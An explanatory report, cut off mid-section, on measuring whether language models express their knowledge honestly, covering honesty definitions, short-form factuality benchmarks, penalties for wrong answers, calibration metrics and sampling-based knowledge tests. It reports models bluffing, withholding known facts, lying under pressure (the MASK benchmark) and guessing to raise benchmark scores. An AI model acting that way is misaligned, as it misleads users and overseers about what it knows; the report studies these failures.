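# Evaluating whether language models express their knowledge honestly beyond short factual questions

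## What it means for a model to express its knowledge honestly

A large language model is a program that writes text. It learns many facts from the very large body of writing it is trained on, but its knowledge has gaps, and it often sounds just as sure when it doesn't know something as when it does. A model expresses its knowledge honestly when it asserts what it knows and signals what it does not know. Researchers have mostly tested this with short factual questions that have one checkable answer, but users often want something longer or more involved, such as an explanation, a letter, or a document with its blanks filled in.

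A user can prompt a model for Barack Obama's date of birth in several ways. "When was Barack Obama born?" is a short-form question, meaning a factual question whose answer is a name, date, number or phrase that a marker can call right or wrong. "Tell me about Barack Obama" prompts a biography, which may or may not include the date. A biography is a long-form answer, meaning a response of a paragraph or more that makes many factual claims. The user can also paste in a half-empty library record, with fields for name, date of birth, birthplace and occupation, and tell the model to complete it. This is an instructed task, meaning the user wants work that meets a specification, and the date matters only because the work needs it.

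The fact is the same in each setting, but some settings leave more room to express doubt than others. Someone who asks the direct question gets an answer, a hedged answer or an admission of ignorance, and can tell which. A biography can omit the date, and the reader cannot tell whether the model didn't know it or was being brief. In the library record, a blank field would honestly signal ignorance but leave the task unfinished. A model could well be honest in one of these settings and not in another.

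Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, use the first two requests as examples. Their sample biography has two sentences. One states that Obama is an American politician, and the other gives his birth year as 1961, hedged with "I think" and "I'm not sure". Each sentence makes one claim, a statement that can be checked on its own (some papers write "atomic fact", "assertion" or "aspect"). The two claims differ in decisiveness, which is how certain a claim sounds to a reader, from 0 for fully hedged to 1 for flatly asserted. Yona and colleagues define it as the probability a reader would assign to the claim being true, based only on the response. Decisiveness doesn't depend on whether the claim is actually true, so a false claim that is flatly asserted would still score close to 1.

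A model abstains when it declines to answer or says it does not know. Yona and colleagues leave abstentions out of their scores because these replies contain no answer to rate. Splitting thousands of responses into claims and rating each one by hand would take very long, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra to extract the claims and rate their decisiveness.

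### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

An answer is accurate if it is true, regardless of what the model knows. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so it applies to a set of answers rather than a single one. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. Honesty depends on whether a claim reflects what the model itself knows.

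In this report, a model knows a fact if it passes a stated test, such as answering correctly when asked several times, and it holds an answer if it gives that answer consistently. These definitions don't require a theory of machine minds. "Honesty" is a looser term. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) uses it for a family of properties that includes truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge, and attaches a separate question to each. This report uses the narrower sense because a model can have some of these properties without the others, depending on how what it knows combines with how it speaks.

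| | Asserted flatly | Hedged or declined |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Honest. The model has the date and states it. | Not honest. The model has the date but expresses doubt, or claims not to know. |
| **Unknown** | Not honest. The date is usually wrong, and now and then a lucky guess. | Honest. The reply may contain a wrong date, but one marked as a guess. |

Examples of language models asserting things they don't know are easy to find. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that a state-of-the-art open-source model, asked for a date only if it knew it, gave three different wrong answers in three attempts: "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". Even without the correct date, a reader could have suspected that the model was guessing, because a model that knew the date would have repeated it.

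If one of those dates had happened to be right, a marker who looked only at accuracy would have given it full credit. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, use a scoring method that reveals such lucky guesses. They ask about things a model should be unable to know, such as invented entities and events after its training data ends, and sort the replies into abstentions, hedges, confident correct answers and confident wrong answers. One score gives credit only for abstentions and hedges. Another gives credit for everything except confident wrong answers. The difference between the two scores equals the share of confident correct answers, which are lucky guesses if the model really lacks the fact. This inference is weaker for their questions about real but very obscure facts, because Şenol and colleagues expect the model not to know these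 facts but cannot guarantee it, so a confident correct answer may reflect knowledge.

When a model hedges on a fact it knows, the reader loses information, even if the hedge looks like modesty. Li and colleagues count a model's failure to express what it knows as dishonest, along with confident error. Yona and colleagues penalise both needless and missing hedges.

A model can be honest or well calibrated without being both. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions, knows 70 of the answers and guesses the other 30, all wrongly. If it says it is "70% sure" of every answer, its calibration is perfect, because 70 of the 100 answers are true. But it has misreported its confidence on every question, expressing too little in the answers it knew and far too much in those it guessed. Now suppose that a model is firmly confident in its answers to all 100 questions, states them without hedging, and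 is right on 60. It has reported its confidence honestly, but it is poorly calibrated because it expresses near certainty and is right only 60% of the time.

The 40 false answers in that second case are sincere errors, and the table has no settled place for them. Judged by what the model believes, they belong in the top left cell, because the model holds the answer and states it. If "known" means "answers correctly", they belong in the bottom left with the invented dates. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) assumes that when a commonly used model gives a wrong answer to a general knowledge question, such as those in the trivia collection TriviaQA, the answer is more likely to be invented than to be a false belief learned in training. The paper rightly does not extend this assumption to TruthfulQA, a test of plausible-sounding misinformation, because a model that has read many times that a broken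 mirror brings seven years of bad luck may give that answer every time.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put these relations into logical form. For every statement S:

- a system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S;
- a system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true;
- a system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.

A system that is honest and not deluded is truthful, so a sincere error comes from a system that is honest but deluded. A system can also say something true without believing it, by making a lucky guess. Evans and colleagues still think a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest, presumably because a system is unlikely to keep guessing correctly over many statements.

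These conditions all apply only to what a system states. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that has no beliefs and never states anything meets all of them. A model that knows Obama's date of birth and declines to give it also meets the honesty condition, because it has asserted nothing it does not believe. So the right-hand column of the table needs a wider definition.

### How researchers define honesty

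In a 2025 survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Li and colleagues call a model honest only if it has both self-knowledge and self-expression, the two criteria they find most widely accepted in earlier definitions. Self-knowledge is a model's ability to recognise what it knows and what it does not, so that it can admit a limit or convey uncertainty. Self-expression is its ability to express its knowledge faithfully, whether that knowledge was acquired in training (parametric) or is in the text the user supplied (in-context).

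The invented dates suggest a failure of self-knowledge, although a model might register that it lacks the date and write one anyway. Failures of self-expression include more than needless hedging. For example, a model may answer "1961" to the direct question and then enter a different year in the library record, an error that neither hedging nor ignorance explains. Li and colleagues describe related cases in which small changes to a prompt lower a model's performance or a user's stated opinion changes its answer. Such failures are the main reason to test the same fact in more than one setting, because a single question cannot reveal them.

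*Alignment for Honesty* takes a plainer definition from Confucius: an honest model answers what it knows and admits what it does not know. These are the top left and bottom right cells of the table. The paper distinguishes honesty from truthfulness, which requires a model to state what is objectively true regardless of what it has learned. It does not consider deliberate lying, which it acknowledges is a simplification.

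Other definitions add requirements. *BeHonest* (2024) requires self-knowledge, non-deceptiveness and consistency, meaning that irrelevant conditions should not sway the model. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state "what they believe and what is factually accurate". A model with a false belief cannot do both, because an accurate statement would contradict the belief. Anyone building a test on that definition would have to choose whether to score statements against the model's beliefs or against the facts.

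### Whether a confident error is dishonest

The invented dates are inaccurate, but researchers disagree about whether presenting them as fact is dishonest. Li and colleagues call any confident presentation of wrong answers dishonest. *HACK* (2025), a study of hallucinations (fluent but false output), reserves "dishonest" for answers that do not align with the model's internal knowledge, so a sincere error would not count. Şenol and colleagues require a speaker's claims to be in proportion to their justification. They conclude that a model can be epistemically dishonest even if it is frequently right, and can be honest even if it is occasionally wrong. None of these positions requires an intent to mislead.

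*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie under pressure. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. Under this definition, a hallucination is not a lie, and a model with many false beliefs can still be honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues worry that people treat benchmarks of factual correctness as honesty tests, so a model seems to become more honest when it has only learned more.

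The worry is justified, but adding intent is not the only remedy. Evaluators can also measure how often a model bluffs on the questions it can't answer, instead of on all questions. Suppose one model knows 90 answers out of 100 and bluffs on the other 10, while another knows 50 and bluffs on 10 of the other 50. Both make 10 unfounded assertions, but the first bluffs on every question it can't answer and the second on one in five. Because models differ in what they know, evaluators have to test each model's knowledge separately before they can calculate this rate.

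Evans and colleagues doubt that an enforceable standard can be based on what a system believes. Developers could build systems in which it is hard to identify any beliefs, and if training rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood, a system might satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They propose instead requiring AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a system could feasibly have recognised as such. The standard applies regardless of why the system made the statement. This suits a regulator, but it would count many sincere errors as violations, so it cannot replace a measure of how well a model reports what it believes.

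According to Li and colleagues, researchers disagree about whether honesty is objective, meaning a match with the facts, or subjective, meaning a match with the model's own state. The objective view serves users, who mostly want the truth, but someone has to supply that truth during training, which becomes hard if models come to know more than their supervisors. The subjective view needs less of this supervision, but it is difficult to establish what the model knows, and a model that reports its knowledge perfectly will still pass on any errors in it.

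Part of the disagreement is over the word "lie". Lying means asserting something contrary to what one believes. Someone who invents a departure time for the last train, with no idea when it leaves, is bluffing. They have not contradicted any belief, but few people would call their answer honest. Both lying and bluffing are failures in how a model expresses its knowledge, and identifying either one does not require establishing intent. A model that makes a sincere error has said what it believes, although its answer is inaccurate and may reveal poor calibration.

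### The gap beyond question answering

Li and colleagues list "Honesty in Instruction-following" among their topics for future work. They write that research on honesty has concentrated on knowledge-intensive question answering, particularly with short answers, and has largely overlooked the instruction-following that real applications call for. Instructed tasks, they write, require broader capabilities and typically involve long output. They ask for evaluation methods and benchmarks, and for ways to improve models in these settings.

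They make the same complaint in several other parts of their survey. Methods that train a model to say "I don't know" usually sample several answers to a question and compare them with the correct one, which is hard to do for a long response with no single correct answer. Wan and colleagues work around this by writing multiple-choice questions about the knowledge an instruction requires and treating the instruction as unknown if the model fails them. This shows what the model knew before it started the task, but not how it expressed that knowledge in its response.

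Li and colleagues do, however, describe earlier work on long text, a method by Farquhar and colleagues that breaks a paragraph into claims and estimates the uncertainty of each. They find that an evaluation of honesty while a model carries out instructions is missing, but their description does not separate the length of the answer from the presence of an instruction. The tasks involving Obama's date of birth do separate them, because the library record is an instructed task with a few words of output, while the biography is long although its request is hardly more demanding than a question. If a model abstains on the direct question but invents a date for the record, the length of the answer cannot be the cause.

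## Scoring answers to short factual questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Benchmarks made of short-form questions usually have hundreds or thousands of them, and the evaluator counts how often the model is right, is wrong or declines to answer. OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, and Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to a cleaner set of 1,000. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 questions on professional and academic subjects for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

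In all three benchmarks the model answers without a search tool, because the aim is to measure what it learned in training. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools answered SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly.

TruthfulQA, an older benchmark (2022), measures how many popular falsehoods a model repeats, not how well it recognises the limits of its knowledge. Developers can therefore raise the score by reducing common misconceptions, without making a model more willing to admit ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that the later stages of training already reduce these misconceptions. Haas and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated, meaning that modern models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

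### Choosing the questions

For SimpleQA, human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" breaks this rule because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, so a writer would have to ask which city or which company. Each writer gave a web page as evidence. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two different websites. A third trainer answered 1,000 of the remaining questions and matched the reference answer on 94.4%. After examining the mismatches by hand, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty.

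The questions also had to be hard. Each writer saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to discard the question unless at least one answer was wrong. Many of the remaining questions are obscure, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

Haas and colleagues found that many of the questions were near copies of each other, including 119 about when a Colombian municipality was founded. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another, and questions whose sources restrict how AI developers use their pages. They then balanced the topics and types of answer, dropped questions on which sources conflicted, and discarded questions that the leading models all got right. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. The average score hardly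 changed, because removing faulty questions made the benchmark easier and selecting for difficulty made it harder again.

Jackson and colleagues automated most of this work. Their program uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to draft questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and to revise or remove unclear ones. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the program narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the questions may favour models in the GPT-5 family.

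The choice of questions affects what an error means. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of questions that reflect the interests of many users, and every answer must appear in Wikipedia. A model has very likely read Wikipedia in training, so if it misses one of these questions, it has probably failed to retain or recall something it read. A model that misses the founding date of a small municipality may never have seen that date in training. The honest reply is "I don't know" in both cases, but models should give that reply much more often on a benchmark of obscure facts than in everyday use, so rates measured on the benchmark don't carry over.

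### Grading the answers

A judge model does the marking. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and returns one of three grades in SimpleQA:

- **Correct:** the reply contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect:** the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- **Not attempted:** the reply does not give the full answer but does not contradict it either, as when the model says that it doesn't know.

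Wei and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT to grade replies. They read 300 of the graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades matched human markers' grades more closely than those of three other models did.

Judges have more trouble with replies that don't clearly fit one grade. Haas and colleagues had the judge grade each reply ten times under SimpleQA's original instructions, then read the replies whose grades varied most. These included approximate numbers, soft refusals and claims that the information does not exist. They then rewrote the instructions to cover such replies. For instance, one reply gave the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 as 8,333, while the reference answer was 8,282. The judge marked this incorrect under the old instructions and correct under the new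 ones, which accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. The judge's instructions are not entirely consistent about this grade. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million.

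How a judge treats hedging matters more for measuring honesty. In SimpleQA, expressing doubt changes the grade only if the model declines to answer. Asked to name Barack Obama's children, a model that replies "Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" gets full credit. A model that suggests a wrong name and recommends checking it is marked "incorrect".

The benchmarks also differ in how they grade replies that list several possibilities. Under SimpleQA's original instructions, "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie" is incorrect. SimpleQA Verified counts such a reply as not attempted unless the model settles on one candidate. AA-Omniscience also counts a reply as not attempted when the model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment and then offers two names.

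### Turning grades into a score

Suppose we ask two models 100 questions each. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 50. Neither model gives partially correct answers. In the formulas below, *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect answers, *a* the number of abstentions and *N* the total number of questions.

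| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 60% | 45% |
| Correct when attempted | c / (c + i) | 67% | 90% |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + a) | 63% | 60% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | 30 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | i / (i + a) | 75% | 9% |

Model A leads on accuracy because it knows more, guesses more, or both. Model B leads on net score, the main measure in AA-Omniscience, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. B also has a far lower hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A gave wrong answers to 30 of the 40 questions it did not get right, and B to 5 of 55. Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but do not change the net score.

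SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified report the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a model can't get a high F-score by answering only the few questions it is sure of. However, the F-score still rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a model gains by answering whenever it is at least 50% sure, but under their formula the threshold is lower. The F-score equals twice the number of correct answers, divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted. Answering a question instead of abstaining therefore adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. This raises the expected F-score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Model B, with an F-score of 60%, would gain by guessing whenever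 it is more than 30% sure.

The F-score can also hide large differences in how often models bluff. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had similar F-scores, 8.2% and 8.6%. But Haiku answered 19.6% of the questions incorrectly and declined three-quarters of them, while GPT-4o mini answered 90.5% incorrectly and hardly ever declined. Their net scores would have been about −15 and −82.

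SimpleQA Verified has a similar case among later models. Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, close to the 55.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the top F-score. But Opus attempted only 35.5% of the questions, while Gemini attempted 98.9%, so Opus came seventh of thirteen models with an F-score of 28.3%. GPT-4.1 ranked fourth, although it was wrong on more than half of all the questions. On net score, Opus would have ranked above GPT-4.1, with about 3 compared to −20.

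### Why accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that a model's initial training on text will leave it prone to inventing some answers even if the text contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays. Developers then train the model further, partly to stop it from confidently stating falsehoods. The paper's second argument is about why this only partly succeeds.

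Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess therefore can't lower the score, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. The paper compares models to students who fill in every blank on an exam with no penalty for mistakes. Suppose that model B stopped abstaining, guessed on its 50 unanswered questions and got 5 of them right. Its net score would fall from 40 to 0, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would see a rise from 45% to 50% and think that the model had improved.

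The paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this right-or-wrong scoring. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may score lower than a passable answer containing a falsehood. The paper therefore argues that more specialised hallucination tests will not be enough while developers compete on benchmarks that penalise models for abstaining.

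The incentive to guess is real, but the paper's case rests on a proof about the best strategy and a survey of scoring rules, and these do not show how much of models' guessing the benchmarks cause. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that other factors also affect guessing. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet declined about 75% of SimpleQA's questions, while GPT-4o declined 1%. Their developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were competing in the same field, so such a large gap would be surprising if the field's benchmarks alone determined how often a model guesses.

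### Setting a penalty for errors

The paper's remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, and to choose the penalty according to how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q)k.

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when *q* is greater than k / (1 + k). Now let *t* be the confidence above which the evaluator wants an answer, and set the penalty at

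k = t / (1 − t).

Then 1 + k = 1 / (1 − t), so k / (1 + k) = t. Answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds *t*.

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, so every error cancels one right answer. AA-Omniscience uses this penalty in its net score, so it rewards a model for answering whenever the model is more than 50% confident. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, which Wei and colleagues had already used as an example. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3, although the September 2025 version of the paper prints it as 2.

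Which model scores higher depends on the threshold. With a penalty of 9, model A scores −210 points over the 100 questions and model B scores 0. With a penalty of 0.5, a gentler option that Jackson and colleagues consider for a future version, A leads by 45 to 42.5. They tie at a penalty of 0.6, which corresponds to a threshold of 37.5%. So someone who would rather have an answer that is probably wrong than no answer, such as a researcher looking for leads to check, could reasonably prefer A. Someone who will act on the answer without checking it should prefer B.

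*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that each test state its confidence threshold in the instructions, because a model can't choose the best time to abstain without being told the penalty for an error. The paper uses the term behavioural calibration for answering exactly when confidence exceeds the stated threshold, whatever that threshold is. Evaluators could check for it by repeating a test at several thresholds. The instructions in AA-Omniscience state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. A later section covers how models behave when the scoring rule is announced.

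### Scoring stated confidence

A penalty for errors tests only whether the model answered when it should have. A model that is 55% confident in a right answer scores the same as one that is 99% confident. To test confidence more finely, evaluators need a numerical confidence level for each answer.

Wei and colleagues measured models' confidence in two ways. They asked models to state a percentage with each answer, and they also asked each question 100 times and recorded how often the most common answer came up. Answers given with higher stated confidence were right more often, but the models consistently overstated their accuracy. With repeated sampling, OpenAI's o1-preview was much better calibrated, and an answer's frequency was close to its chance of being right. The overstatement may partly reflect the choice of questions. Wei and colleagues kept only questions that at least one OpenAI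 model had got wrong, so a model that was well calibrated on questions in general could look overconfident on these.

There are three common ways to score such numbers. Let *N* be the number of answers:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin: Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|. Lower is better.
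- **The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* in each answer and the outcome *z*, where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong: (1 / N) × Σ (c − z)². Lower is better.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

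In the table below, three models each give ten answers, of which six are right. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60% on all ten (6 right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model D | 90% on five (5 right), 70% on five (1 right) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Model E | 100% on five (5 right), 20% on five (1 right) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

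For example, Model D has 90% confidence and 100% accuracy on its first five answers, a gap of 0.10. On the other five, it has 70% confidence and 20% accuracy, a gap of 0.50. Each group is half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30. For the Brier score, each of the first five answers contributes 0.01. In the second group, the right answer contributes 0.09 and each of the four wrong ones contributes 0.49. The total is 2.10, or 0.21 per answer. For AUROC, the six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 20 pairs, and the other 4 are ties, which count as half each, so the AUROC is 22 / 24, or 0.92.

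Model C is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so it cannot help a user decide which answers to trust. Model D is badly overconfident, but its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones well, and a user who learned to distrust its "70%" answers could make good use of it. Model E ranks its answers exactly as D does, so it has the same AUROC, but its confidence also matches its accuracy. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, so it cannot show which one is poor. C and D have similar Brier scores even though C fails only at ranking and D only at calibration.

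Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar split in models trained to report their confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. One of their rewards was z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. With three such methods, ECE fell during training from 23.8–25.8% to 7.8–14.2%, as the models' average confidence moved closer to their accuracy. But AUROC also fell, from 70.8–73.5% to 64.1–68.0%, where 50% is chance, which means their confidence became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

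Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models using only a few confidence values. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%, and they gave high confidence to most of their wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that a model already produces. A model that almost never gives a confidence of 20% has little chance to learn when it should, so it mostly shifts between the few values it already uses until its average confidence is about right.

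The fall in AUROC did not appear in most of the final tests. Four of the five reinforcement learning methods ended with a higher average AUROC than the untrained model, both on eight mathematics benchmarks and on eight benchmarks outside mathematics. AUROC fell more clearly on test questions when Wang and colleagues used a different method, training the model directly on examples with suitable confidence values. On TriviaQA, this cut ECE from 36.9% to 15.2% but lowered AUROC from 75.8% to 64.1%. When they followed this direct training with reinforcement learning, both measures improved on TriviaQA, so calibration can improve without making discrimination worse.

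ECE would still have been misleading on its own. On the reading test DROP, one of the reinforcement learning methods had an ECE of 2.3%, mainly because the model was right 83% of the time and stated confidences close to that figure. Its AUROC was only 59%, so its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Applying the direct method first raised AUROC to 76%, but it also raised ECE to 13.6%, so an evaluator who reported only ECE would have concluded that it made the model worse.

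### Reading the AA-Omniscience results

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in late 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but of the questions they did not get right, they answered 64% and 81% incorrectly, respectively. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

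Scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, in the results as they stood on 1 November 2026, the leading net score was 54. A different model led on each measure:

| Measure | Leading model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
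| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The formulas show roughly how these models behaved. Claude Fable 5.1's net score of 46 was 22 points below its accuracy, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Since it failed to get 32% right, its hallucination rate was about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong. Fable resembles model A, and Carbon resembles model B. Argon was not among the top three on net score, so it must have scored no more than about 46. Since it made so few errors, it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

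Models probably did not get their high scores by memorising the questions. Artificial Analysis publishes only a tenth of the questions, and across 86 models the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the private ones.

A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. Suppose a very small model knows 5 answers out of 100, gets 1 wrong and abstains on the other 94. Its hallucination rate is 1 / 95, or about 1%. A large model that knows 70 answers, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 24 has a rate of 6 / 30, or 20%. The small model has abstained on nearly everything it didn't know, which is honest, but it is of little use as a source of facts. It is also less reliable when it does answer, with 5 of its 6 attempts right (83%), against 70 of 76 (92%) for the large model. The large model's hallucination rate is higher partly because it has fewer questions left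 on which to abstain, and these may be harder to recognise as unknown.

In the launch results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates, at 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. It gave more wrong answers than right ones, so its net score was about −6, worse than if it had refused every question. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like this may suit systems with a search tool, where an admission of ignorance can prompt a search. Someone relying on the model alone can learn little from its hallucination rate without also knowing its accuracy.

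### What these scores leave untested

None of these scores can show whether an abstention was honest. Model B declined 50 questions. Its net score and hallucination rate would be the same whether it knew none of the answers and was right to decline, or knew 30 of them but withheld those. A correct answer is also ambiguous, because it may be a lucky guess. Measuring confidence helps identify lucky guesses, but it covers only the questions the model answers.

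The benchmarks also leave out long-form answers and instructed tasks, where doubt is harder to express. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that answers short questions factually will also write factual long answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* can apply its theory to a biography only by counting the whole text as an error if it contains a single falsehood. It acknowledges that measuring the degree of error would be more natural, which evaluators can do by checking each claim separately.

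An evaluator who tests the same facts in those settings also needs separate evidence of whether the model knows them. If a model declines to give a date when asked but later states it in a biography, the evaluator cannot tell whether it withheld the date the first time or invented it for the biography without that evidence.

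## Finding out what the model knows

Evaluators need evidence of what a model knows from outside the reply they are judging. If a model counted as knowing exactly the facts its reply stated correctly, they could never classify an abstention as withholding or a correct answer as a lucky guess. They therefore look at the model's other answers to the same question, the probabilities behind those answers, or the text the model learned from.

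### Sampling several answers

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. If a model always picks the most probable token, the result is called its greedy answer. If it instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it may answer the same question differently each time, and each answer is called a sample. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens.

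Evaluators test whether a model knows something by sampling several answers and comparing each with the gold answer, the one they take to be right. The share of correct samples estimates the model's chance of answering correctly. This method works with any model they can query, and a model that is guessing wildly at a date is unlikely to be right several times. However, it requires a gold answer for every question, and it gives a number between 0 and 1, while evaluators usually want a yes or no.

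UNCLE, a benchmark that the next section covers, counts a fact as known if at least one of five samples is correct. If the model has a chance *p* of answering correctly each time, the fact passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. A fact that the model gets right 20% of the time therefore counts as known with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Stricter rules give very different results:

| Chance of a correct answer | Known if at least 1 of 5 correct | Known if at least 3 of 5 correct | Known if all 5 correct |
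|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

The one-correct-answer rule gets easier to pass as the number of samples grows. With twenty samples, a fact that the model gets right 20% of the time would pass 99% of the time. The rule also fails on questions that are easy to guess. With five samples, a model that answers a yes-or-no question at random would pass 97% of the time.

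To see how this changes an honesty score, suppose a model abstains on 100 questions. If it had to answer, it would be right 90% of the time on 10 of them, 20% of the time on another 40, and never on the other 50. Under the most lenient rule in the table, we would expect about 37 of the answers to count as known, so 63% of the abstentions would be honest and the rest would be withheld knowledge. Requiring three correct samples lowers the number of known answers to about 12 and raises the share of honest abstentions to 88%. Requiring five raises it to 94%, even though the model's behavior is the same in all three cases.

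The effect reverses if the model flatly gives wrong answers to the same 100 questions. The lenient rule classifies about 63 of them as bluffs and the other 37 as errors on known facts, while the strictest rule classifies 94 as bluffs. A stricter rule makes a cautious model look more honest and a bold one look less honest. It is unclear whether a model knows a fact that it gets right one time in five, so evaluators should report how the score changes with the threshold.

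Evaluators also have to decide how to treat abstentions during the knowledge test itself. Counting them as failures would let a model that withholds facts pass as ignorant. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) exclude abstentions and calculate the share of the remaining samples that are correct. A model that answers correctly once and declines seven times therefore gets a perfect score based on a single answer.

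### Measuring agreement between samples

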